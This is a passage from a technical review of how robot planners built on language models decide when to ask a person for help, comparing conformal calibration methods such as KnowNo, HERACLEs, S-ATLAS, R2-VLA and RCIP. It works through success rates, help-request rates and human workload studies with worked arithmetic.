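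The penalty disappears if the model guesses one meaning and scores the other just below 0.20. But the average cross-entropy then rises from 0.693 for an even split to 0.916, so guessing lowers the total loss only if 0.30λ is more than 0.223, or λ is above 0.74. Wang and colleagues tested no value that high. At a threshold of 0.40, λ only has to be above about 0.20, so guessing would lower the total loss at λ = 0.3. A small λ is therefore safer when instructions are ambiguous.

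If the model learned to guess, its wrong guesses would lower the final threshold, and the robot might ask more questions about clear instructions.

### Rewarding well-chosen questions

A more direct approach is to train the decision to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains software agents with a reward called Ask-F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were needed) and recall (the share of needed questions that the agent asked). If 60% of tasks need a question, an agent that asks every time has a recall of 100% but a precision of 60%, for a combined score of 0.75. Training improved both measures on new tasks, and agents that asked better questions also completed more tasks. A model trained only on database queries asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that a robot might not need separate training for every kind of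 task, although none of these tasks involved a robot.

*PACT* (2026) trains a household assistant to choose between "Ask" and "NoAsk", using a cost c for each question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 − c | −c |
| Don't ask | −1 | 1 |

If the chance that a question is needed is q, the average reward is q − c for asking and 1 − 2q for not asking. Asking is therefore better when q is greater than (1 + c)/3, which is 40% when c = 0.2. Even with no penalty for asking (c = 0), the assistant shouldn't ask when q is below 33%, because correctly acting alone has a higher reward than asking an unneeded question. PACT also enforces a daily limit on questions.

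With this kind of reward, the success rate depends on the penalty the user sets for asking a question. KnowNo users choose the success rate directly, and the number of questions depends on that choice. The two approaches can be combined because the probability of "NoAsk" is a confidence score, so a developer could calibrate a threshold for it on new labelled tasks. Gao and colleagues' squared-error reward, which trains a model to report calibrated probabilities after reasoning, could also supply scores for KnowNo's rule.

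*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) also considers whether the answer will be useful. Its robot explores an area while a remote operator watches, and learns from recorded missions when to send an alert. The reward increases with exploration progress and falls when an alert is unnecessary or the operator's help is ineffective. The model includes the operator's expertise, which the robot can't observe directly, so the same uncertainty could justify an alert to an expert but not to a beginner. Under KnowNo's rule, the robot would ask both, because the rule assumes the person always knows the right action.

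## Why do longer tasks bring more requests?

Each decision in a task is another chance for the robot to ask for help or miss the right action. To keep the success rate of the whole task on target, calibration has to make each decision safer, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often at every step. In a sorting task with three decisions, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks.

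### Calibrating on the worst step

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction holds only if new examples come from the same source as the calibration examples. Single steps of a task don't meet this condition, because what the robot sees at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example. Its score is the lowest confidence score that the right action received at any step, so a task with right-action scores of 0.92, 0.35 and 0.81 has a score of 0.35. Calibrating on these task scores gives a single threshold, t, that applies at every step. Labelling 400 tasks took about four hours.

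The proof that this protects the whole task has four steps:

1. By the ranking argument, a new task's score reaches t with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. The lowest number in a list reaches t exactly when every number does. A task score of at least t therefore means that the right action is in the prediction set at every step.
3. Each set depends only on the current scores and t, so the robot can build the sets one at a time without knowing what comes later.
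4. The calibration tasks contain only scenes that follow right actions. As long as every set contains the right action, the robot either takes it alone or the person picks it, so the robot stays in scenes of that kind. It can leave them only after a miss, which ε already covers.

Step 4 needs more care when a task can be done in several correct orders, such as picking up three blocks. Calibration then follows the highest-scoring acceptable action at each step. The person has to make the same choice, so KnowNo lists the options by score and asks for the highest acceptable one. If the person picks a different acceptable block, the robot follows a sequence of actions that the calibration didn't cover.

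### How length lowers the threshold

Suppose misses at different steps are independent. For a task of T steps to succeed with probability 1 − ε, the prediction set at each step must include the right action with probability (1 − ε)^(1/T). For a 95% target and ten steps, this is 0.9949, so the robot can miss the right action at only about 0.5% of steps. If the robot asks for help at a fraction h of steps, the fraction of tasks with at least one request is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

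| Steps | Misses allowed per step | Tasks with a question, h = 10% | Tasks with a question, h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 27% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 65% | 97% |
| 30 | 0.17% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The threshold drops because longer tasks put more right-action scores in the calibration set. With 400 tasks and a 95% target, the threshold is the 20th-lowest task score. That is the 20th-lowest of 400 right-action scores if each task has one step, and close to the 20th-lowest of 4,000 if each has ten.

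For example, suppose right actions score below 0.20 at 5% of steps and below 0.04 at 0.5% of steps. Going from one step to ten then lowers the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.04. Suppose also that the runner-up reaches 0.20 at 10% of steps and 0.04 at 30%. The robot asks for help in 10% of one-step tasks and 97% of ten-step tasks. If the threshold had stayed at 0.20, it would ask in 65% of ten-step tasks. The average number of questions per task rises from 0.1 to 3. For long tasks, this average is a better guide to the person's workload than the share of tasks with a question, because nearly every task has at least one.

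The steps of a real task are rarely independent. If one unstated preference affects every step, the misses fall in the same few tasks, and so do many of the questions. In the extreme case, where any task with a miss has one at every step, the robot could miss the right action at 5% of steps and still meet a 95% target for whole tasks. Worst-step calibration benefits from this overlap because it measures whole tasks. Dividing ε equally among the steps would not, and Ren and colleagues criticise earlier robotics work for being too conservative in this way.

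Using one threshold for every step leads to extra help requests when some steps are harder than others. *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) reports how often several robot models completed each instruction in a chain of five, given that they had completed the earlier ones. Without the extra training that the paper proposes, all five models did worse on the fifth instruction than on the first. One of them, VLA-Adapter, completed 99.1% of first instructions. Had it kept that rate, it would have finished 96% of the chains, but its rate on later instructions fell as low as 92.4%, and it finished only 77%. If a planner's scores weaken in the same way, the late steps determine the threshold, and the robot also asks for help more often at the easy early steps.

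### The sorting robot

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences. The person liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the prompt included only some of these preferences. Over 50 trials, 76% of the robot's plans and 74% of its tasks succeeded, against a target of 75%.

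With h = 0.58 and three steps, the formula predicts a question in 93% of tasks, and the robot asked in 92%. If the questions had all fallen in the same tasks, the robot would have asked in only 58% of them, so the questions were spread across tasks roughly as independent ones would be. The formula also fits an uncalibrated method from the same experiment, which asked at 72% of steps. It predicts a question in 98% of that method's tasks, and the method asked in all of them. The grid-world results of Wang and colleagues fit too if a CoFineLLM mission takes about seven steps.

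A robot that always took its first choice planned 41% of the sorting tasks correctly. If the three steps in each task are independent, its first choice was right at about 74% of steps, because 0.74³ is 0.41. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, although its first choice was probably wrong at only about 26%. As in the kitchen trials, some of the questions it asked when its first choice was right were probably still reasonable.

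### Splitting a long mission into parts

Long instructions can also make the scores worse. In *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 missions in which a robot moves objects between locations, sometimes in a required order. SayCan, an earlier planner that takes the top-scored action and never asks for help, correctly planned 96% of missions with one delivery, 40% of those with two, and 14% of those with four to six. If two deliveries in one mission were only as hard as two separate ones, the rate for two would have been about 92%. The model had the whole mission in its prompt at every step and had to work out what to do next.

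Their proposed alternative, HERACLEs, takes this work away from the language model. The user writes the mission in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "deliver the pen, but only after an apple or a drink". The formula still describes each delivery in ordinary English. A symbolic planner, conventional software that follows the formula exactly, picks the next delivery, and the language model plans only that one. With no requests for help, HERACLEs correctly planned 96% of single deliveries and 93% of the longest missions.

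HERACLEs uses worst-step calibration, but when several actions remain, the robot requests another delivery that would also advance the mission from the symbolic planner before asking a person for help. In the pen example, the planner begins with "deliver a drink", but the model can't determine which of two places to go to. The planner switches to the apple, and the robot continues without asking for help. If the mission requires a drink and the scene has both water and Coke, the planner has no alternative delivery, so the robot asks the person.

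Wang and colleagues compared its help rates with KnowNo's on 111 missions, most of them with four to six deliveries.

| Model | Success target | HERACLEs | KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | 90% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 2-13B | 95% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8B | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8B | 95% | 24% | 71% |

HERACLEs asked for help only 2.6% of the time with GPT-3.5 and a 95% target, and 9% of the time with Llama 2-13B. These rates probably count decisions rather than missions, because help raised the success rate with Llama 2-13B from 81% to 93%. That 12-point gain would be difficult if the robot asked in only 9% of missions.

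Llama 3-8B planned 90% of missions correctly without help, more than Llama 2-13B, yet HERACLEs asked for help about twice as often with Llama 3-8B. A model can plan accurately by scoring the right action highest and still trigger many requests, because the threshold depends on how low that action's score can fall. Each calibration set had only 20 missions, so for a 95% target the threshold is the lowest score the right action received at any step of any mission, and a single bad step can determine it.

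In another test, Wang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the prompt while keeping the number of actions fixed. They gave the robot the same four deliveries each time but merged more and more of them into a single phrase for the language model to plan. With Llama 2-13B and a 90% target, the help rate was 10% with four separate deliveries, 35% with two merged, 50% with three merged and 85% with all four merged. Each figure is an average over only ten calibration sets, but the increase is too large to come from sampling alone.

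HERACLEs asks the person fewer questions but requires a temporal logic formula at the start, while KnowNo received only an English translation of that formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) addresses this requirement by translating ordinary instructions into temporal logic, with a conformal guarantee on the translation.

### Teams of robots

Adding robots also lengthens the sequence of decisions. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), robots take turns choosing an action, and each one sees what the others have chosen. Three robots working for ten time steps make 30 decisions, and the paper's method, S-ATLAS, calibrates on the worst of them.

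On 110 household missions for teams of one to 15 robots, the share of decisions that needed a person was:

| Model | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2-7B | 25% | 40% |

Even at the lowest rate, 4.4% per decision, a mission with 30 independent decisions would have a 74% chance of at least one help request.

Treating the team as a single robot would shorten the sequence of decisions but make each one much harder. With 28 possible actions each, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. For two robots and a 90% target, the joint planner asked for help 88% of the time with Llama 2-7B, against 29% for S-ATLAS. With Llama 3-8B, the rates were 30% and 8%. Some increase is expected because a joint decision covers both robots. But if the two robots needed help independently, S-ATLAS would need help on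 50% and 15% of joint decisions, far below the joint planner's rates.

KnowNo's usual shortcut of having the model propose four options works less well as robots are added. GPT-3.5's list contained a valid joint action at 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Asking for ten options instead of four did not change the figure for three robots.

When a robot in S-ATLAS is left with several possible actions, the team can also choose again in a different order, and the robot asks a person only if this fails. In one case, a robot was unsure whether to go to a water bottle or to the closed fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, only the fridge remained as an option. Reordering changes little in the prompt besides the robot's number, so the original uncertainty probably came from the model's sensitivity to wording. One reordering resolved two of the five cases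 that Wang and colleagues tried.

But retrying can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the right action has a 10% chance of being missing under each order. A robot that retries once can fail because of a miss under either order, so in the worst case its failure rate in a one-step task is 20%. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee survives because the calibration missions also vary the order. But the robot accepts a new order only when it leaves one action for each robot, and the model can be confident in a wrong action. In their tests with GPT-3.5, the success rate reached 94.6% for a 90% target, but those tests allowed no retries, so they don't show whether the guarantee holds when robots retry.

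### Setting the limit from complete runs

Worst-step calibration needs a correct action labelled at each step. This suits a planner that picks from a list, but a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and many slightly different movements can work. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) instead runs whole tasks and counts how many fail.

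In its system, R2-VLA, a small added network predicts how far the model's next movement is from what an expert would do. The robot asks when this predicted error exceeds a limit, and a separately trained expert model, standing in for a person, supplies the movement. R2-VLA sets the limit as follows:

1. Choose ten candidate limits.
2. Run the robot on the same 200 calibration tasks with each limit, recording the failures and the share of decisions at which it asks.
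3. For each limit, calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly ε. Keep the limit only if this probability is at most 0.5%, which holds the total risk of keeping a bad one to 5%.
4. Among the limits that remain, use the one with the lowest help rate.

When the robot tests ten candidate limits against an 80% success target, a limit passes if at most 25 of 200 runs fail (87.5% success), compared with 30 if there were only one candidate. The robot has to test each limit separately because asking for help at one step changes the scenes that follow, and a stricter limit doesn't always lead to more questions.

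The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, one of which consists of long tasks. The help rates below are the share of decisions on which the planner asked for help.

| Model | Other three groups: target, help rate | Long tasks: target, help rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 65%, 14–17% | 35%, 35% |
| OpenVLA | 75%, 27–32% | 40%, 45% |
| π0-FAST | 80%, 42–45% | 40%, 66% |

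The long tasks needed more help per decision even though their targets were about half as high. With π0-FAST, using expert movements for 66% of decisions raised success on long tasks only from 34% to 43%. KnowNo assumes that an answer corrects the step. Here, the expert can also fail, and its help may come after the robot has made mistakes.

The timing of requests still mattered. Across all four groups, π0-FAST succeeded on 72.0% of tasks while asking for help at 49% of decisions. With the same number of requests at random moments, it succeeded on 65.5%. When the limit was based on the spread of the model's own action probabilities, it asked more often (59% of decisions) and succeeded slightly less often (70.2% of tasks).

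The success rates are hard to reconcile with the calibration rule. A limit passes for an 80% target only if at least 87.5% of the calibration tasks succeed, but π0-FAST reached 79% to 83% on new tasks. The mismatch is larger with 50 calibration tasks, where the rule allows at most two failures (96% success) but success on new tasks was 79% to 84%. Either the calibration tasks were easier than the test tasks, or the experiments used a looser rule than the published one. The mismatch matters for the claim to control the failure rate, but not for the comparison with random requests.

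More calibration data reduced help requests, as the rule implies. With π0-FAST, the average help rate fell from 55% with 50 calibration tasks to 46% with 400, while success stayed near 72%. The robot also stored the expert's corrections as examples for later tasks, which lowered the help rate over successive rounds. Each update changes the robot's behaviour, so each round needs new calibration runs.

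### Worst steps or complete runs?

Calibration on complete runs uses only the final result of each task. Worst-step calibration counts a task against the robot if the right action scores too low at any step, even if the robot could have recovered by opening a second cupboard after trying the wrong one. Where mistakes are easy to undo, a robot calibrated on complete runs should therefore need to ask fewer questions. Calibration on complete runs also accounts for physical failures and bad advice.

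Testing ten limits on 200 tasks takes 2,000 complete runs for each group of tasks. This is easy in a simulator, but at one minute per run a physical robot would need 33 hours, with an expert available throughout. KnowNo can test any threshold on the same 400 labelled tasks without moving the robot. Worst-step calibration is more practical for a planner that chooses from a short list, while complete runs make more sense for continuous movement, where nobody can label a single right action.

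Other recent work supplies scores that either kind of calibration might use. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) treats the confidence at each step as the probability that the whole task will succeed. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) calibrates such predictions for four models, including π0, which produces continuous movements and has no token probabilities. *VLAConf* (2026) doesn't need token probabilities because it estimates task success from the model's internal features.

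Using the probability that the whole task will succeed to trigger questions requires care, because that probability is lower when more steps remain. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, the probability is about 90% at the start and 99% at the last step. A robot that asks whenever the probability is below 95% would ask at only the first five steps, although all ten are equally reliable.

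Some systems, including HERACLEs and S-ATLAS, look for alternatives to asking a person for help. The R2-VLA paper describes two others from 2026. ReconVLA compares several candidate movements and carries out the least uncertain one, while a system by Ghaleb and colleagues can pause to look again or switch to a fallback plan. If a second look resolves even a few uncertainties in a long task, the robot could avoid several requests for help.

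## How much human effort does a higher success rate cost?

In KnowNo's kitchen trials, asking for help on 67% of tasks raised the plan success rate from 62% to 87%. Per 100 tasks, that is 67 requests for 25 more correct plans, or about 2.7 requests for each failure avoided. Asking this often is better than never asking only if one failure is worse for the user than 2.7 requests. The ratio is the same when the robot's physical mistakes are counted, because the share of tasks it completed also rose by 25 points, from 51% to 76%.

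KnowNo needed more help in the three-step sorting task, about five requests for each failure avoided. It asked for help at 58% of steps, or 1.74 times per task, and the plan success rate rose from 41% to 76%.

### The success–help curve

Each of these help rates applies to one success target. Lowering ε raises both the success rate and the help rate, and plotting one against the other for many values of ε gives the success–help curve. Ren and colleagues drew this curve for the simulated tabletop tasks by varying ε from 0.25 to 0.01. Direct prediction, which did better than the conformal version of introspective planning, has no ε to vary, so it gives only a single point.

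The shape of the curve depends on how well the scores identify the tasks that need help. Suppose the person sees every option and always chooses the right one. A request then changes the outcome only when the robot's first choice is wrong, which in the kitchen was 38% of the time. If the robot asks on a random share h of tasks, its success rate is 0.62 + 0.38h. This is a straight line, and the robot makes 2.6 requests for each failure avoided. A robot that asked only when its first choice was wrong would make one request per failure avoided and reach 100% success at a help rate of 38%. Real scores should give a curve between these two, steep at first and then flatter as the robot starts asking about tasks it would probably have got right. When instructions are ambiguous, no scoring method can predict which guesses will be wrong, so the curve stays below the ideal.

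At a help rate of 67%, the random line gives a success rate of 87%, the same as KnowNo's. If the trials with and without help are comparable, a robot that asked on random tasks and listed all five options would have done as well as KnowNo with the same number of interruptions. But the person would have had more to read, because the average set would have contained 3.7 actions instead of 2.22.

One reason for this poor result is that KnowNo can ask for help and still fail, because the right action may be missing from the list. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) tested several rules on a two-armed robot that puts household items into bins. With a 75% target, the robot using KnowNo's rule asked for help on 93% of tasks and planned 75% of them correctly. With a rule that listed every option whenever the scores were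 too spread out, it asked on 88% and planned 94% correctly. When there are only a few options, a robot that has already interrupted someone should probably show all of them.

With better predictions, the robot needs less help to reach a given success rate, because fewer of its first choices are wrong. Lidard and colleagues showed this with a robot car that had to guess which of five hallways a simulated human driver would take. With three prediction models, plans succeeded 59%, 68% and 100% of the time without help. At an 85% target, the reported help rates were 27%, 4% and 0%. These can't be shares of tasks, because the second model's success rate rose by 19 points, which would require help on at least 19% of tasks. The paper lists the same help rates for tasks and for steps, so they are probably shares of steps, with ten predictions in each task.

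### How much of KnowNo's saving comes from its rule?

Ren and colleagues mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, an uncalibrated method that uses the same letter scores. Simple Set adds actions, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores sum to more than 1 − ε, as if the scores were true probabilities.

The two rules can disagree about the same scene. In the rotten-apple example, the top two scores are 0.56 and 0.20. At a threshold of 0.21, KnowNo keeps only the top action, so the robot acts. At an 85% target, Simple Set needs at least three actions, because the top two scores add up to only 0.76, so the robot asks for help. Under Simple Set, the robot acts without help only when the top score is very high, whereas under KnowNo it can act on a moderate score if every other score is low.

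On the tabletop tasks, KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set to reach the same success rate. The gap widened as the instructions became more ambiguous and reached 24% at some success levels. That is the largest gap on the curves, so a typical user would see a smaller reduction in help.

For the kitchen robot, Ren and colleagues used simulation to find that Simple Set would match KnowNo's success rate at ε = 0.24 instead of 0.15. Both methods then planned 87% of tasks correctly, but Simple Set asked for help on 81% of tasks and KnowNo on 67%. The methods used the same scores and had the same success rate, so the 14-point difference comes from their different rules for keeping actions.

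The sorting task also shows what calibration adds:

| Method | Success target entered | Steps with a request |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Set at the user's target | 75% | 87% |
| Simple Set, adjusted to match KnowNo's success | 58% | 72% |
| KnowNo | 75% | 58% |

Finding the right setting for Simple Set saved 15 points, and switching to KnowNo's rule saved another 14. Calibration provides the first saving automatically.

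Lidard and colleagues also compared the methods at similar success rates, and KnowNo's rule had no clear advantage. Its help rate was higher than Simple Set's in the hallways (58% against 54%) and when following a person around a simulated house (58% against 56%), but two percentage points lower in each of two sorting tasks. KnowNo's lower help rate in Ren and colleagues' kitchen may therefore depend on how PaLM-2L distributes its scores.

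### Choosing ε from the costs

Suppose a failure costs the user as much as r requests. The total cost per task, measured in requests, is

requests per task + r × failure rate.

The best ε minimizes this total. The table uses invented figures for a robot whose first choice is right 62% of the time.

| Success rate | Requests per task | Extra requests per further failure avoided | Total cost, r = 3 | Total cost, r = 20 |
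|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | | 1.14 | 7.60 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 5.20 |
| 85% | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.85 | 3.40 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.6 | **0.83** | 2.53 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 3.4 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 5.0 | 0.93 | **1.10** |

Lowering ε is worthwhile as long as avoiding one more failure takes fewer than r extra requests. If fetching the wrong drink is about as annoying as three questions (r = 3), the best target success rate here is 90%. If the mistake could ruin a microwave, the best target is 99% or higher.

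The average number of requests per failure avoided can be misleading. At 95% success, the robot makes 70 requests per 100 tasks and avoids 33 failures, an average of 2.1 requests per failure avoided, which seems acceptable when r = 3. But going from 90% to 95% takes 3.4 requests for each additional failure avoided, so the user should stop at 90%.

A developer can estimate these figures by applying each possible threshold to the 400 labelled calibration scenarios and counting the help requests and misses. Choosing ε after seeing the counts slightly weakens the guarantee, so the developer should set the final threshold on fresh data.

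The robot could instead weigh the risk of a mistake against the burden of asking at each decision. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when r × (1 − top score) is greater than 1. For r = 3, the robot would ask whenever the top score was below 0.67. Unlike KnowNo's rule, this one needs well-calibrated scores, because an overconfident model would act when it should ask.

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) minimise how often an agent seeks help while capping the share of useful requests it misses. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result is above a fixed threshold. In the kitchen, help would be useful on 38% of tasks, so missing at most 10% of these would limit failures to 3.8% of tasks if the answers were always right. The policy also avoids asking which cola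 to bring when either will do, because the answer wouldn't improve the result.

An agent can learn whether help would have been useful only by asking for it, so Kiyani and colleagues' method has the agent sometimes ask at random, even when help seems unlikely to be useful. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, including simulated household planning. The agent asked far less often than when the model decided for itself, and it missed a similar or smaller share of the cases where help would have been useful. They treat every request as an equal burden and leave requests of varying burden to future work.

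### Limiting requests as well as failures

Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), the method that Lidard and colleagues propose, lets the user limit requests as well as failures:

1. List many possible settings, each with a threshold and a temperature for the scores. Lidard and colleagues used 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures.
2. Apply the settings to 400 calibration scenarios, counting how often the right action is missing and how often the robot asks.
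3. Keep a setting only if both counts are low enough to be convincing evidence that the true rates are within the user's limits.

With 99% probability, every setting that remains meets both limits. If no setting remains, the method can't certify that the robot will meet both, as happened in the hallway task when the limits were too strict. The user then has to accept more failures or more questions, or find a better model.

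The limit on requests is looser for tasks with several steps because, after a mistake, the robot may reach scenes that the calibration set doesn't cover, where it could ask for help more often. RCIP therefore adds the allowed miss rate to the request limit used in calibration. If the user allows misses in 15% of tasks and wants requests in at most 35%, calibration has to hold requests to 20%.

It is uncertain how much RCIP reduces help requests. In the hallways, its reported help rate was 27%, compared with 58% for KnowNo, at almost the same success rate. But on the household navigation task, it reportedly succeeded 86% of the time with no requests, while a robot that always followed its first choice succeeded 61% of the time. Changing the temperature doesn't change which goal scores highest, so it can't easily explain this difference. The reductions in the two sorting tasks with real robot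 arms were smaller and more believable. Help requests fell from 98% to 87% of tasks in one and from 93% to 85% in the other.

The calibration in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* minimises requests subject to the failure limit, so it requires no second limit. The user may still get more questions than they would tolerate.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, use reinforcement learning to set two thresholds. Their model gives one answer at high confidence, a set of answers at moderate confidence, and no answer at low confidence. In the same way, a robot could act, ask the person to choose from a list, or hand over the task. The training minimises a weighted penalty that includes wrong answers, set size and abstentions.

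Tayebati and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with open models and reported coverage above 90%. But their measure counts some abstentions toward coverage, and they adjust the thresholds using test-set results. A robot would need a fresh calibration set before its user could rely on a guarantee like KnowNo's.

### What if people answer wrongly?

The calculations so far assume that people always choose the right action. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested how well people use prediction sets in randomised trials with 600 paid participants. Participants identified an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name referred to. Some worked without help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets with about the same coverage.

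People were most accurate with conformal sets on all three tasks, but they still made many mistakes. In the emotion task, the set contained the right label 92% of the time, but participants chose it only 59% of the time, while the model's first choice was right 67% of the time. Participants' accuracy fell to 57% when the average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77. Conformal sets made people clearly faster on only one of the three tasks.

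People probably make fewer mistakes about their own preferences than about a stranger's emotions. Someone who wants a Coke will rarely ask for a Pepsi. The results are more relevant when a robot asks about a fact, such as whether a bowl is microwave-safe, or when a remote operator answers on someone else's behalf.

Even occasional mistakes make success more expensive. If a share w of answers is wrong, KnowNo's gain in the kitchen falls by up to 67w successes per 100 tasks:

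| Wrong answers | Successes gained per 100 tasks | Requests per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 22 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 18 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 12 | 5.8 |
| 37% | about 0 | no benefit |

If people sometimes answer wrongly, asking is worthwhile only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the robot's by more than 1/r. Suppose a failure is as bad as ten requests (r = 10) and the person is right 95% of the time. The robot should then ask only when its first choice has less than an 85% chance of being right. For factual questions, this condition will become harder to meet as planners improve.

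*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't specify the best way for a person to use a prediction set. A set with two bowls looks the same whether their scores were 0.44 and 0.41 or 0.70 and 0.25. The scores don't matter to someone who knows which bowl they want, but someone who is unsure might choose better if they could see them.

### Does every question cost the same?

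In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured the effort of answering questions from a robot that picks up food for people who can't feed themselves. In an online study, 14 people with mobility limitations, 89 people without them and three therapists simulating such limitations answered questions while doing other tasks. The questions varied in type, difficulty and frequency, and participants rated their workload after each one. Banerjee and colleagues used the ratings to predict how much effort the next question would take, given the recent ones. Their robot asks only if its uncertainty about the best action outweighs the predicted effort.

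They then tested the robot with 19 people. It was 26% more successful than a robot that never asked, and the change in workload was 47% smaller than with a robot that always asked.

In their simulations, reducing effort in this way also made the robot less successful. When the robot used workload predictions for people without limitations, it asked 87% of the time and had an average task score of 0.67, compared with 0.29 for a robot that never asked. People with limitations and the therapists reported slightly higher workload (0.40 against 0.36), and when the robot used predictions based on their ratings, its score was only 0.34. The people who most needed the robot would have been asked fewer questions but helped much less successfully, so users should probably be able to set the balance between effort and success themselves.

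The wording of a question also matters. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students memorise ten words while walking to a workstation, and a robot interrupted to ask where they were going. The questions had almost no effect on memory, but students rated the robot as less helpful when it asked. Students found the robot significantly more distracting when it asked an open question ("What station are you going to?") or spoke from five metres away, but not when it asked a yes-or-no question. This favours a short list of options over an open request for help. The study probably overstates the annoyance, because the robot fetched the right pen whatever the student answered, so the questions had no visible benefit.

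Fewer requests don't always mean less work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 20 people supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, while also checking photos of objects it had found. Each person tried three systems for ten minutes:

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | | 47% | 63% |
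| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |

Workload was highest without alerts, probably because people had to keep watching the robot. Some participants said alerts helped most when they were busy with the photos. Trust didn't differ significantly between the three systems.

People can also help by watching the robot, because it can't ask about mistakes it doesn't notice. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave restaurant customers a button to press when a robot waiter made a mistake. The robot then worked out what had gone wrong and tried again. The success rate was 55% over 38 orders without the button and 86% over 50 orders with it.

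The button accounts for only about half of this improvement. Customers used it to rescue eight of the 50 orders, and without those rescues the success rate would have been 70%. They pressed it eight times, or about once per failure avoided, compared with 2.7 requests for KnowNo. However, the number of presses doesn't include the effort of watching the robot, and some customers missed its mistakes or didn't press the button. Average anxiety fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, although different people took part in the two experiments.

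*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people using language-model agents as daily assistants. It found that involving users in planning or carrying out tasks had no significant effect on their trust, but involving them in carrying out tasks did affect the effort they reported.

There is little evidence about people who live with a robot that asks for help. The studies of workload and interruptions didn't use conformal planners, and the sessions were short, at ten minutes per system with the Spot and about an hour and a half in Banerjee and colleagues' online study. Sessions this short can't show whether someone who answers 67 questions per 100 tasks for months would start choosing the first option without reading the rest.
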